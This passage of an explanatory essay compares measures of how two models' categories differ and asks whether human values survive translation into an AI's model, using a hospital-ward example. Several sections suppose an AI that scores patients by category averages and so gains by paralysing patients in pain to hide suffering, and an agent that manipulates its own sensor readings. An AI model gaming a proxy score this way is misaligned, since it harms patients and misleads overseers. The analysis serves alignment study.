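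Two years later, Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, asked which other measures have the same convenient properties. One property is that distances add up along a route through the common refinement. Starting from people's 12 / 34 / 56, splitting each of "comfortable" and "suffering" adds 0.667 bits, and then merging states 2 and 3 to reach the AI's partition adds 0.333 bits. The total is 1 bit, which is the distance between the two models. Going through the common coarsening instead would give a total of 1.667 bits. Another property is that each part of the population counts in proportion to its size. The two models are 1.5 bits apart among living patients, who make up two thirds of all patients, and they agree among the dead, which again gives 1 bit.

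Meilă proved that, under mild conditions, the variation of information is the only measure with these properties, apart from the choice of unit. It uses a logarithm because distances must add up: the distance for splitting everything into K equal blocks, plus the distance for then splitting each block into M, must equal the distance for splitting into KM blocks at once. Only multiples of the logarithm do this. Since log n grows without limit as the number of states n increases, no measure that runs from 0 to 1 can have all the properties. A distance of 1 bit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many states there are. With six equally likely states, the maximum is 2.585 bits.

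A bigger problem is that the sum doesn't show which model merges categories. The AI with the row 1 / 2 / 3456, which groups the suffering with the dead, is also exactly 1 bit from people's model, but its two numbers are reversed, with 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the human category and 0.333 about its own.

Conditional entropies are robust to noise. The loose sensor that reduced the two models' common information from 0.918 bits to zero raised the uncertainty about the human category only from 0.333 to 0.337 bits. But we can't calculate conditional entropies without records of both categories for the same patients. If the hospital knew only how often each category occurred, and that "dead" always meant "no pulse", the uncertainty about the human category could be anything from 0 to 0.667 bits.

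Small samples are also misleading. Suppose an AI assigns 100 patients at random to 100 categories, and half the patients are in pain. The categories contain no information about pain, so the true uncertainty is 1 bit. But in the sample, many patients will have a category to themselves, so the calculated uncertainty will be only about 0.4 bits. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) examines ways to correct such measures for chance. A correction matters most for models with very many categories, which trained networks may well have.

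### Counting the patients to move

We could instead count how many states must change category for one partition to refine the other. The AI's partition needs one change. If state 3 moves from "still" to "agitated", the row becomes 1 / 2 / 34 / 56, which refines people's partition. People's partition needs two changes to refine the AI's.

To find these numbers, we take each block of one partition, find the block of the other that overlaps it most, and count the states in the first block that fall outside the overlap. Adding up these counts gives one number, and repeating the process with the partitions swapped gives the other. The documentation for the split-join distance function in igraph, a network-analysis package, recommends reporting both numbers, because a zero means that one partition is a refinement of the other. Their sum is a metric named after Stijn van Dongen.

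The count, one state in six, is also the error rate of someone who sees the AI's category and makes the best possible guess at the human one.

A popular alternative, the Rand index, is the share of pairs of states on which two partitions agree. In the hospital, people's model and the AI's agree on 12 of the 15 pairs. They disagree on three because people group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the AI groups 2 with 3. As Meilă points out, a drawback of counting pairs is that each part of the population counts in proportion to the square of its size. If living patients made up a tenth of the records instead of two thirds, the variation of information would fall from 1 bit to 0.15, but the corresponding pair-counting distance would fall to about a fortieth of its value. Researchers could therefore make two models look almost identical by adding records of people who died long ago.

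### Testing predictions

So far we have compared how two models sort states, not what they predict. Earlier, a simple causal model N was an abstraction of a detailed one M if intervening and then simplifying gave the same result as simplifying and then intervening. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far apart the two results can be:

error = max over u and i of d( τ(M(u, i)), N(u′, i′) ).

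Here d is a distance between states of the simple model, and the maximum runs over all background conditions u and all allowed interventions i. The translation from u to u′ is the one that makes the error smallest. The paper's running example is a model of El Niño that other researchers had learned from maps of wind and sea temperature. Its predictions were useful but not exact.

The result depends heavily on d, which the user has to choose. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a researcher who isn't interested in gender and so gives errors about it zero weight. Similarly, a hospital that gave comfort a low weight would get an excellent score for a model that could not detect pain.

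The worst case can also be too strict because it counts methods nobody would use, such as setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define versions that average over background conditions, over the likely ways of carrying out an intervention, or both. Another version measures the probability of an error above some threshold, for users who care only about serious errors.

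Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, measure errors in both directions between two models. They define four errors, which differ in where the intervention starts and where we compare the outcomes:

| Error | Intervention described in | Outcomes compared in |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the detailed model | the simple model |
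| Information loss | the detailed model | the detailed model |
| Superresolution information loss | the simple model | the simple model |
| Superresolution consistency | the simple model | the detailed model |

Information loss is always at least as large as the other three measures. Consistency error alone is a poor guide, because a model with only one state has zero consistency error. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) gives a less extreme example, an abstraction with no consistency error but a substantial information loss of 0.44 on the paper's scale. A different simple model also has no consistency error but reduces the loss to 0.24.

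Minimizing the wrong error can lead to bad predictions. In a simulated study of smoking, Zennaro and colleagues looked for one abstraction that minimized consistency error and another that minimized information loss. The first matched the detailed model's health index for smokers almost exactly. But when they fed its results back into the detailed model to predict the rate of car accidents among smokers, they got 34% instead of the correct 77%. The second gave 68%.

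All these definitions assume that one model is simpler than the other, with a function from detailed states to simple ones. Cross-cutting models have no such function in either direction, but we can translate with probabilities instead. On the hospital ward, "still" becomes half comfortable and half suffering, and "suffering" becomes half still and half agitated. We can then let one model predict the effect of an action on all the patients, translate its prediction, and compare it with what really happens. The table gives the largest error in the probability of any outcome:

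| Action | AI's prediction in people's categories | People's prediction in the AI's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Stop the paralysing drug | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Switch on the pump | 1/12 | 1/6 |

The errors arise because the actions change the share of still patients who are suffering. After the pump calms the thrashing patients, only a third of still patients are suffering, but the translation continues to count half of them as suffering.

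The zero errors for waiting mean only that the translation gets the proportion of suffering patients right. It gives every still patient a 50% chance of suffering, including those who are certainly suffering and those who certainly aren't. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their error measures. Two laboratories whose models agree perfectly will send the same proportion of patients for further tests, but not necessarily the same patients.

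### Comparing models on every decision

A model that is good enough for one decision may be useless for another. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. A source here gives a signal whose probabilities depend on the true state. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states Blackwell's theorem that this happens exactly when we can reproduce the worse source by adding noise to the signals of the better one. One direction is easy to show, because anyone with the better source can add the noise and then decide as they would have with the worse one. The harder direction is that if no added noise can reproduce the supposedly worse source, that source is better for some decision.

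Each state of a patient belongs to only one AI category, so the AI's category is a source without noise. Adding noise to it can reproduce people's categories only if each AI category lies inside a single human one. For partitions, Blackwell's order is therefore the same as refinement. This means two models cut across each other exactly when each is better than the other for some decision. For example, people's model is better for deciding who needs a painkiller, while the AI's is better for deciding who might fall out of bed.

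Entropy can rank two noisy sources wrongly for a particular decision. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the state is A, B or C, and we choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 only in state B and another that gives a reward of 1 only in state C. One source leaves 1.25 bits of uncertainty about the state and another leaves 0.91, but the best average reward is 1/2 with the first and 3/8 with the second. The second source is mostly good at recognising state A, where our choice makes no difference.

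Any two partitions have a common refinement and a common coarsening, but *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) proves that the same need not hold for two noisy sources. There may be no least informative source among those at least as informative as both, and no most informative source among those no more informative than either. If people's judgements of comfort are noisy, there may be no single best way to combine them with an AI's.

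### The largest possible loss

Blackwell's order gives only a yes or no. Lucien Le Cam turned it into a number in 1964. The deficiency of the AI's model relative to people's is

δ = min over K of max over s of TV( K(A(s)), H(s) ).

In this formula, A(s) and H(s) are the AI's and people's categories for state s, and K is a possibly random rule for guessing the human category from the AI's. TV is the total variation, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any outcome. We choose the best rule and look at the state in which it does worst.

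In the hospital example, the best rule for "still" is to toss a coin between "comfortable" and "suffering". This rule is wrong half the time in states 2 and 3, so the deficiency is 1/2. The deficiency in the other direction is also 1/2. For partitions in general, the deficiency is 1 − 1/k, where k is the largest number of one model's categories that a single category of the other overlaps.

Le Cam's main theorem connects this to decisions by limiting how much extra loss the poorer source can cause, whatever the decision, when losses range from 0 to 1 (*Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, 2016). Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, extends the result to sets of sources, showing that the largest shortfall in payoff again equals the smallest error in reproducing the signals. In the hospital example, the AI's model falls furthest short of people's when the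 decision is whether to treat a patient who is equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3. People's model always leads to the right choice, while the AI's does so half the time.

Wang's theorem also bears on whether several AI models could make up for each other's gaps. Suppose one AI separates only the comfortable from everyone else, and another separates only the living from the dead. Together they determine all of people's categories. But if staff can consult only one of them for each decision, neither is enough to name the human category. The theorem implies that, for exact partitions, if no model in a set refines people's model, there is a single decision for which people's model does better than every model in the set.

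If we know how common each state is, we can average the error over states instead of taking the worst one. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) calls this a weighted deficiency, and *On Experiments* (2025) gives the corresponding theorem about decisions. For partitions, it equals the share of patients to move, which is 1/6 for the AI's model and 1/3 for people's. Conditional entropy is also a loss, for someone who must assign a probability to each human category and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (2018) uses the same kind of penalty to define a deficiency. The measures are therefore closely related, and differ mainly in which decisions and which mixtures of patients they cover.

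### One patient in 8,000

Suppose 8,000 patients are lying motionless. One is in pain and paralysed, 4,000 are asleep, and 3,999 are resting awake. People distinguish all three groups. One AI identifies the patients who are resting awake but groups the patient in pain with the sleepers. Another AI identifies the patient in pain but cannot tell the sleepers from those resting awake.

| Measure | AI that misses the pain | AI that confuses sleep with rest |
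|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the human category | 0.0017 bits | 1 bit |
| Patients to move | 1 | 3,999 |
| Deficiency, all decisions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deficiency, only decisions about painkillers | 1/2 | 0 |

Conditional entropy puts the AI that misses the pain about 600 times closer to refining people's model than the AI with the harmless confusion. Deficiency registers the missed pain but gives both AIs the same score, because some conceivable decision depends on whether a patient is asleep. Only the measure in the last row ranks the two AIs as a patient would, and we had to specify which decisions matter to calculate it.

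The worst case is so much worse than the average partly because it allows the mixture of patients to change. With the mixture fixed and payoffs between 0 and 1, missing one patient in 8,000 can reduce the average payoff by at most 1/8,000. For the distinction to be important with the same mixture, the stakes have to be higher. If untreated pain is as bad as 4,000 unnecessary painkillers, the hospital does equally badly by treating everyone in the AI's mixed category or no one in it.

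### Requirements and changing conditions

| Measure | What we need to know | What happens if the mixture of patients changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional entropies | both categories for the same patients, and how common each combination is | they change |
| Share of patients to move | the same | it changes |
| Abstraction error | a translation between the models and a set of interventions | depends on the version |
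| Deficiency | every possible state and both models' categories for it | nothing |

The first two measures can grow by at most a factor of r if no state becomes more than r times as common as before and both models keep sorting states as they did. But r can be large. In a unit where a third of the motionless patients are in pain, a third are asleep and a third are awake, the AI that misses the pain leaves 0.667 bits of uncertainty, the same as the AI that confuses sleep with rest.

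Unlike worst-case abstraction errors, averaged ones depend on how common the background conditions are. Zennaro and colleagues suggest testing only how each variable responds when all its direct causes are fixed, so that changes in how common those causes are don't affect the result. In their simulation, an abstraction chosen this way was wrong about lung cancer rates by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for one chosen using a broader set of interventions. This works only if the simple model's own causal links stay the same. On the hospital ward those links change, because the proportion of "still" patients who thrash when the drug stops depends on how many of them were in pain.

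Deficiency avoids the problem of changing mixtures, but it depends on what we count as a state. If we treat the loose sensor as random noise, the AI can still report whether a patient is alive, and the deficiency is about 1/1,000. If we count "comfortable with a loose sensor" as a separate state, the deficiency is 1/2, because the AI always registers "no pulse" in that state.

It is also much easier to show that a deficiency is large than that it is small. One pair of patients whom people separate and an AI always groups together is enough to prove that the deficiency is at least 1/2. To prove that it is zero, we would have to check every possible state, including those missing from the data. The scalp recordings used to train the classifiers included no one who was awake but paralysed, so no calculation from those data could have put an upper limit on the classifiers' error for such a person.

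## Whether what people value survives translation

An AI's model can leave out some distinctions without doing harm. If a hospital's AI confuses sleeping patients with resting ones, it does little harm, because hardly anyone's preferences depend on that difference, but confusing sleeping patients with patients in pain would do a lot. To find out whether an AI's model can represent people's goals, we therefore need to check only the value-relevant variables, the ones that people's preferences depend on.

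### A test for each variable

A value-relevant variable V survives exactly in the AI's model if it has only one value within each AI category. Anyone who knows the AI's category A can then work out V, so V = g(A) for some function g. The original hospital AI groups the states as 1 / 23 / 4 / 56. "Alive" survives because each category contains only living patients or only dead ones. "Suffering" does not survive, because "still" contains both the sleeping patient in state 2 and the paralysed patient in state 3.

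This test is easier to pass than refinement. The AI with the row 1 / 2 / 3456 groups the suffering with the dead, so its model doesn't refine people's, but it still distinguishes comfortable patients from the rest. If people cared only about how many patients were comfortable, that model would contain everything they valued.

If a variable people value survives translation, a correct translation exists, but someone still has to find it. The AI also has to predict how that variable will change. An AI that used people's own grouping, 12 / 34 / 56, would preserve "suffering" exactly but could not predict what the pump would do.

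*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then looks in that model for the variable its goal mentions. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the agent has to recognise both John Smith and his health, but the learned model may contain no matching variable. The design's advantage is that the goal refers to a variable in the model and not to what the sensors register, so the agent in the paper's worked example has no reason to manipulate its own observations, although it could.

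### Three routes for a goal

Suppose people score a comfortable patient +1, a suffering patient −1 and a dead patient 0. These crude numbers are enough to compare three ways of giving the hospital AI the goal.

One way is to use only the common coarsening, which separates the living from the dead. People and the AI apply this distinction identically, so neither can misunderstand the other. But half the living patients are comfortable and half are suffering, so their average score is 0, the same as for the dead, and the scores give the AI no reason even to keep patients alive. If people told the AI to keep them alive, it would still be indifferent to how the patients felt. A thrashing patient can pull out a breathing tube, so the AI could have a reason to paralyse patients in pain but no reason to relieve their pain.

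Another way is to use the common refinement, 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 56, whose blocks have exact scores of +1, +1, −1, −1 and 0. But states 2 and 3 produce the same monitor readings, so an AI that comes across a motionless patient can only assign probabilities to them. If they are equally likely, the expected score is 0.

The remaining way is to keep the AI's own four categories and give each one the average score of the patients in it:

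Ū(b) = Σ U(s) P(s | b),

where U(s) is people's score for state s and b is the AI's category. "Active" gets +1, "still" gets 0, "agitated" gets −1 and "no pulse" gets 0. Someone has to know the mix of patients to calculate this, because the two models alone would allow any score for "still" from −1 to +1.

Averaging is worse than using the refinement when the AI acts, although both give 0 for a motionless patient about whom nothing else is known. With the refinement, the AI can represent the fact that a paralysing drug moves a patient from state 4 to state 3, and can remember this afterwards, without a new sensor.

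### What happens when an AI acts on an average

The table compares the change in the averaged score with the true change for four things that staff could do:

| Action | True effect | Change in averaged score | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyse a thrashing patient | 4 becomes 3 | +1 | 0 |
| Use the pump on a thrashing patient | 4 becomes 2 | +1 | +2 |
| Wake a comfortable sleeper | 2 becomes 1 | +1 | 0 |
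| Sedate and relieve a paralysed patient in pain | 3 becomes 2 | 0 | +2 |

Giving the paralysing drug to a thrashing patient leaves them in as much pain as before, but the AI would count it as a gain of 1 because the patient moves from "agitated" to "still". It would count the same gain for using the pump, which does relieve the pain, and no gain for treating a paralysed patient who is in pain.

No score for "still" can solve the problem, because in the AI's model the drug and the pump both turn an agitated patient into a still one. The AI must therefore rate them equally, although their true values differ by 2.

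The averaged score is wrong here because paralysing a patient changes the mix of patients behind the average. At first, one in two still patients is suffering. After staff paralyse the thrashing patient, two in three are, and the correct average for "still" falls from 0 to −1/3. Even if the hospital kept updating the average, the AI would have a reason to use the drug. If the still patients include k suffering patients for every comfortable one, their average is (1 − k)/(1 + k), and paralysing one more thrashing patient appears to raise that patient's score by 2/(1 + k). This gain shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero.

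The mistake is larger when hidden suffering is rare. If only one still patient in 8,000 is in pain, "still" has an average score of 0.99975, so paralysing a thrashing patient seems to raise the score by nearly 2. The AI would therefore have the strongest incentive to hide pain in a hospital with an excellent record.

Real paralysing drugs change the mix in the same direction. The review *Neuromuscular Blocking Agents in Anesthesia* notes that these drugs neither sedate patients nor prevent them from forming memories. It cites a 2021 meta-analysis that put awareness during paralysis at 12.3% among ventilated patients in emergency departments and intensive care, though the better studies found rates between 1.9% and 3.4%. *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask is associated with lower incidence of intraoperative awareness* compared surgical patients and found that the odds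 of awareness were 4.64 times as high in those given a paralysing drug, although the uncertainty range runs from 1.19 to 18.04. This is partly because paralysis prevents the movements that would otherwise alert staff.

To evaluate an action correctly, the AI has to use the probability of each state given both the category and how the patient came to be in it. The nurse who straps patients down would get this wrong by treating them like patients who were already lying still. Averages give the right answer when an action leaves the mix of states within each category unchanged. They also give the right answer when the variable survives exactly, because each category then contains only one value of it. Worst-case measures avoid the problem because they don't depend on the mix.

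### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc proposed a general method for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one. An agent could avoid the need for this by having goals only about its own sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this option because people care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that cares only about its sensor readings may try to manipulate them.

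Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state from each current state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method looks for two probabilistic maps between the models' states. For each new state, φ gives a probability for each old state, and φ⁻¹ does the same in the opposite direction, although it need not be a true inverse.

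As described earlier, the aim is to predict in one model by translating into the other and back. De Blanc chooses the two maps to minimise the total error:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns of two matrices. For a column with true probabilities p and approximate ones q, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q). (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the sensor terms, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

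In the corridor example, the agent can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The matrices for the old model contain only zeros and ones, so a table can replace them:

| Place in old model | Move left | Move right | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay at 1 | go to 2 | left end |
| 2 | go to 1 | go to 3 | neither |
| 3 | go to 2 | go to 4 | neither |
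| 4 | go to 3 | stay at 4 | right end |

The new model is the same except that it has three middle places instead of two. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **New 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
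| **New 3** | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| **New 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **New 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map φ⁻¹ starts from the old places, so here each column adds up to about 1:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New 1** | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| **New 2** | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| **New 3** | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| **New 4** | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| **New 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

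De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but a state that starts at the middle place of the new corridor returns there only 28% of the time. Predictions in the middle are also poor. An agent at new place 2 that moves right arrives at new place 3. In translation, the agent starts at old place 2 and moves right to old place 3, which translates back to new place 4 with probability 71.5% and to the correct place with probability only 28.3%. The example works well largely because the goal concerns an end of the corridor, which the sensor identifies in both models.

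### Objections to the method

De Blanc's method gives each state a new score by averaging the old scores, weighted by φ, so an agent that relies on it can make the same mistake as the hospital AI. Also, the weights come from matching the two models' predictions rather than from counting how often each case occurs.

Another problem is that de Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone labels the states. Suppose the old model has two states, "comfortable" and "suffering", which give the same sensor reading, and each has a 10% chance of turning into the other every hour. The new model has the same structure. A map that matches each state with its counterpart has zero error, but so does a map that swaps them, and an agent that used the swapped map would try to make patients suffer. The method can tell a good state from a bad one only if they differ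 in behaviour or sensor readings, and people may care about the difference between states that are identical in both.

In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter called the search for specific algorithms premature, because choosing and replacing a model raises so many unsolved philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used the KL divergence, which depends on the order of its two arguments. A reasonable defence is that the divergence becomes infinite if the translation gives zero probability to something that can happen, so the maps have to give every real possibility some probability. The asymmetry doesn't favour either model, because the criterion treats each one in turn as the truth.

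De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It applies only when both models have the same actions and sensor readings, and de Blanc left continuous models and models with different time steps for others to work on.

### Variables that every accurate model contains

De Blanc starts with two particular models, while Wentworth and Lorell ask which variables would survive translation into any model that another agent might use. In their theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but use different hidden variables. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when either observation alone determines Alice's variable. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent.

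This condition is enough. If each observation determines Alice's variable, the two observations always give the same value for it. Once we know Bob's variable, the observations are independent, so the values they give are too. Two independent values can always match only if neither varies, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's.

Unlike "suffering", "alive" nearly meets the condition, because a monitor and a physical examination will each nearly always show whether a patient is alive. Values that concern private experience or events that leave a single trace are therefore not guaranteed to survive translation, though they may still survive in a particular AI's model. For example, the AI that also runs the drug pumps has separate states for the sleeping patient and the paralysed one, although no theorem guarantees this.

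The approximate version of the theorem does little to ensure that rare cases survive translation. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Either batch nearly determines the majority result, and the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result. This is a small amount for many purposes, but a model that ignored the one patient in 8,000 who is in pain and paralysed would lose only 0.0018 bits, well within that tolerance.

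The agents also have to agree very closely in their predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. These agents hold very different views, so the example partly reflects how KL divergence measures distance. But people often build an AI to predict better than they do, so such close agreement is a demanding assumption.

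*A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes a more general theory by Sam Eisenstat. It covers models with many hidden variables, each of which helps to explain a different group of observations. Two models that organise this information as efficiently as possible must agree on each variable once we include the broader variables above it. The perfect version similarly requires that any single observation in a group determines the variables the group shares. The theory therefore extends the guarantee to more complicated models, but not to a feeling that most observations don't reveal.

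### Whether concepts have to come first

If an AI's model lacks a variable, nobody can teach the AI to value it. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) concludes that researchers should align an AI's concepts with people's before trying to align its values. It compares the problem to scientific frameworks that "cut across the same conceptual space in different ways". It also gives the example of young children, who often believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child could both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about how to do it.

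They add that the usual way of training AI systems on human feedback rewards behaviour. People rank an AI's outputs, and the AI learns to produce outputs that rank highly. Nobody knows exactly how this changes its concepts, or whether it makes them more like people's.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, make the argument formally for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. Someone who stands in a bike lane may not have noticed it. An observer who assumes that everybody understands the street perfectly could conclude that this person wants a bicycle to hit them. Instead of inferring only the person's rewards R, the observer should also infer T̃, the simplified model that the person uses to plan:

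P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

They cite a limit on how much performance an AI can lose by using the true model T in place of T̃:

loss ≤ γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

Rmax is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each step relative to the one before. The last factor is the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action. Rane and colleagues take the formula to show that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, which does not show that the loss will be large. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the total weighted rewards of two policies can differ by at most 20. If the models disagree completely about a single action, the formula's upper limit is 180, which is too high to be informative.

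Their simulation is better evidence. In three mazes, a simulated person prefers a pink goal to a yellow one. The person doesn't notice that some of the obstacles have gaps leading to the pink goal, so in two of the mazes the pink goal seems out of reach and the person goes to the yellow one. An AI that inferred only rewards confidently concluded that the person preferred yellow. An AI that also considered whether the person had noticed the gaps inferred the preference for pink correctly.

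Rane and colleagues then gave the same task to 100 people, and 70% of them answered this hardest case correctly. In the other three cases, at least 98% did. The participants' average answers correlated more strongly with those of the AI that considered the gaps (0.97) than with those of the other AI (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that some people might overlook the gaps. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's concepts when prompted, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

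The maze is easier than the hospital because the simulated person's model is a coarser version of the AI's. The AI can see the gaps, and the person ignores them, so the AI only has to consider that someone might be making fewer distinctions than it does. In the hospital, people make a distinction that the AI lacks. Suppose the AI watches a nurse give painkillers to some still patients and not to others. No concept it can build from its own four categories will explain her choices, so it can only treat them as random.

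The claim that concepts come first is correct in a limited sense. An AI can represent a goal exactly only if its model keeps the variables in that goal, but its other concepts can differ from people's. To identify those variables, we need to know something about what people value. This is a reason to learn concepts and values together, as the AI in the maze did, instead of one after the other. An AI could also behave well without the right concepts as long as it only encountered situations like those in which people had corrected it.

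### Adding the missing distinction

The most direct remedy is to add the missing distinction to the AI's model. This requires evidence that separates the cases, which a new sensor may provide. *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block* proposes a monitor for people who are awake but paralysed. When someone tries to move, certain brain rhythms weaken over the area that controls movement, and scalp electrodes can detect this even if no muscle responds.

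A sensor for attempted movement could miss suffering, because some aware patients may not try to move. Pandit describes a technique in which an inflated cuff keeps the paralysing drug out of one forearm, so the patient can still move that hand. Studies of it consistently find that patients do not move the hand spontaneously to alert staff. According to *Making brain monitoring routine*, existing brain monitors also often predicted poorly in studies which patients would respond to a command, although many of these studies used deliberately low doses of anaesthetic.

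Hospital records could add a useful distinction at much lower cost. *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder among mechanically ventilated emergency department survivors* reports that between 20% and 45% of emergency patients receive no sedative or painkiller after staff insert a breathing tube. About 90% receive a paralysing drug for the procedure. An AI that knew which drugs each patient had received could separate "still and sedated" from "still, paralysed and not sedated". Neither category would match "suffering" exactly, but staff would know which patients to check. The AI could also represent the fact that a paralysing drug given alone leaves pain unchanged.

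### Staying uncertain

If the distinction is unavailable, the AI can at least treat the value of "still" as unknown instead of replacing it with a single number. One cautious rule is to give each category the score of its worst member, so that "still" gets −1. This removes the incentive to hide pain, because paralysing a thrashing patient now correctly seems to gain nothing. But using the pump also seems to gain nothing, and waking a comfortable sleeper seems to gain 2, so the AI has an incentive to disturb people's sleep.

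Caution works better when some action is good enough in every case. Guidelines recommend giving both a sedative and a painkiller to anyone who receives a paralysing drug, so staff don't have to work out which patients would otherwise be aware. *Guideline-Concordant Sedative and Analgesia Use in Critically Ill Patients* found that intensive care units did this on 95.1% of patient-days. Suppose 2% of paralysed patients would be in pain without these drugs. Treating everyone is then worthwhile if untreated pain is more than 50 times as bad as an unnecessary dose. This policy depends on people already knowing that a patient who is still may be in pain. An AI that had never distinguished still patients who are in pain from those who aren't would not know that it needed such a policy.

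### Asking people

People can draw distinctions that the AI doesn't, so it could ask them about any of its own categories whose members they might value differently. It would first have to recognise which categories those are. If staff give different answers about patients whom the AI treats as identical, that suggests its model is missing something, although some of the differences may be human error.

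Answers to factual questions are not enough to teach an AI what people value. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* includes a puzzle about where an AI would learn people's values if its training data contained only their answers to objective questions. In the hospital example, such answers could teach the AI to distinguish state 2 from state 3, but not to tell which one people prefer.

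The person who knows most about the pain may also be unable to answer. With the forearm technique, an anaesthetist can ask a paralysed patient to squeeze a hand. *General Anesthesia* cites a study in which 5% of patients responded to such commands just after staff inserted a breathing tube, with a higher rate among younger patients. Asking patients after they wake up misses many of these episodes, because some who followed commands remember nothing. Yet *Making brain monitoring routine* notes that no hospital uses the technique routinely. Staff have to inflate a cuff on the arm before they give the paralysing drug, so an AI that decided to ask only once the patient was still would be too late.

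## Where trained AI models merge and split human distinctions

We know the hospital AI's categories because we invented them, but researchers who study a trained model have to infer its categories from its answers or from the numbers inside it. If the model fails a test for some distinction, it may lack the distinction, encode it without using it in its answers, or encode it in a form that the test misses. New sensors or training data could supply a missing distinction, but adding them would be wasted effort if the test missed one that the model already encodes.

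### Two routes to the same corner

A language model learns by predicting the next item in a sequence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that making legal predictions in some small world can be weak evidence that a model has learned that world's rules. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move from more than 99% of positions.

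Two stricter tests examine which continuations a model allows after pairs of sequences. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. It finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other, and counts how many of them the model gets right.

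To try out the tests, they trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. The map has 4,580 intersections, and the state is the taxi's position and destination.

| Routes used in training | Legal next turns | Compression test passed | True differences found | Position readable from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 91% |
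| Near-shortest routes | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 92% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

A model fails the compression test when it splits a state that the street map treats as one, and it fails the distinction test when it merges states that the map separates. The random-walk model almost never merges distinct states but splits half of them, so its grouping is close to a refinement of the map's. The other two models both split and merge states, so their groupings cut across the map's.

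These scores may make the two models look worse than they are. A model trained only on efficient routes may miss some true differences simply because its training data contains no legal but pointless turns. The compression test is also strict. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each turn at least a 1% chance, and any difference between the continuations allowed after the two sequences counts as a failure.

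Still, the weaknesses matter in practice. The shortest-route model normally produced a valid route 99% of the time, but only 8% of the time when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with another legal turn chosen at random. The random-walk model still succeeded 74% of the time when they replaced three turns in four, although its training had also included many more unusual routes.

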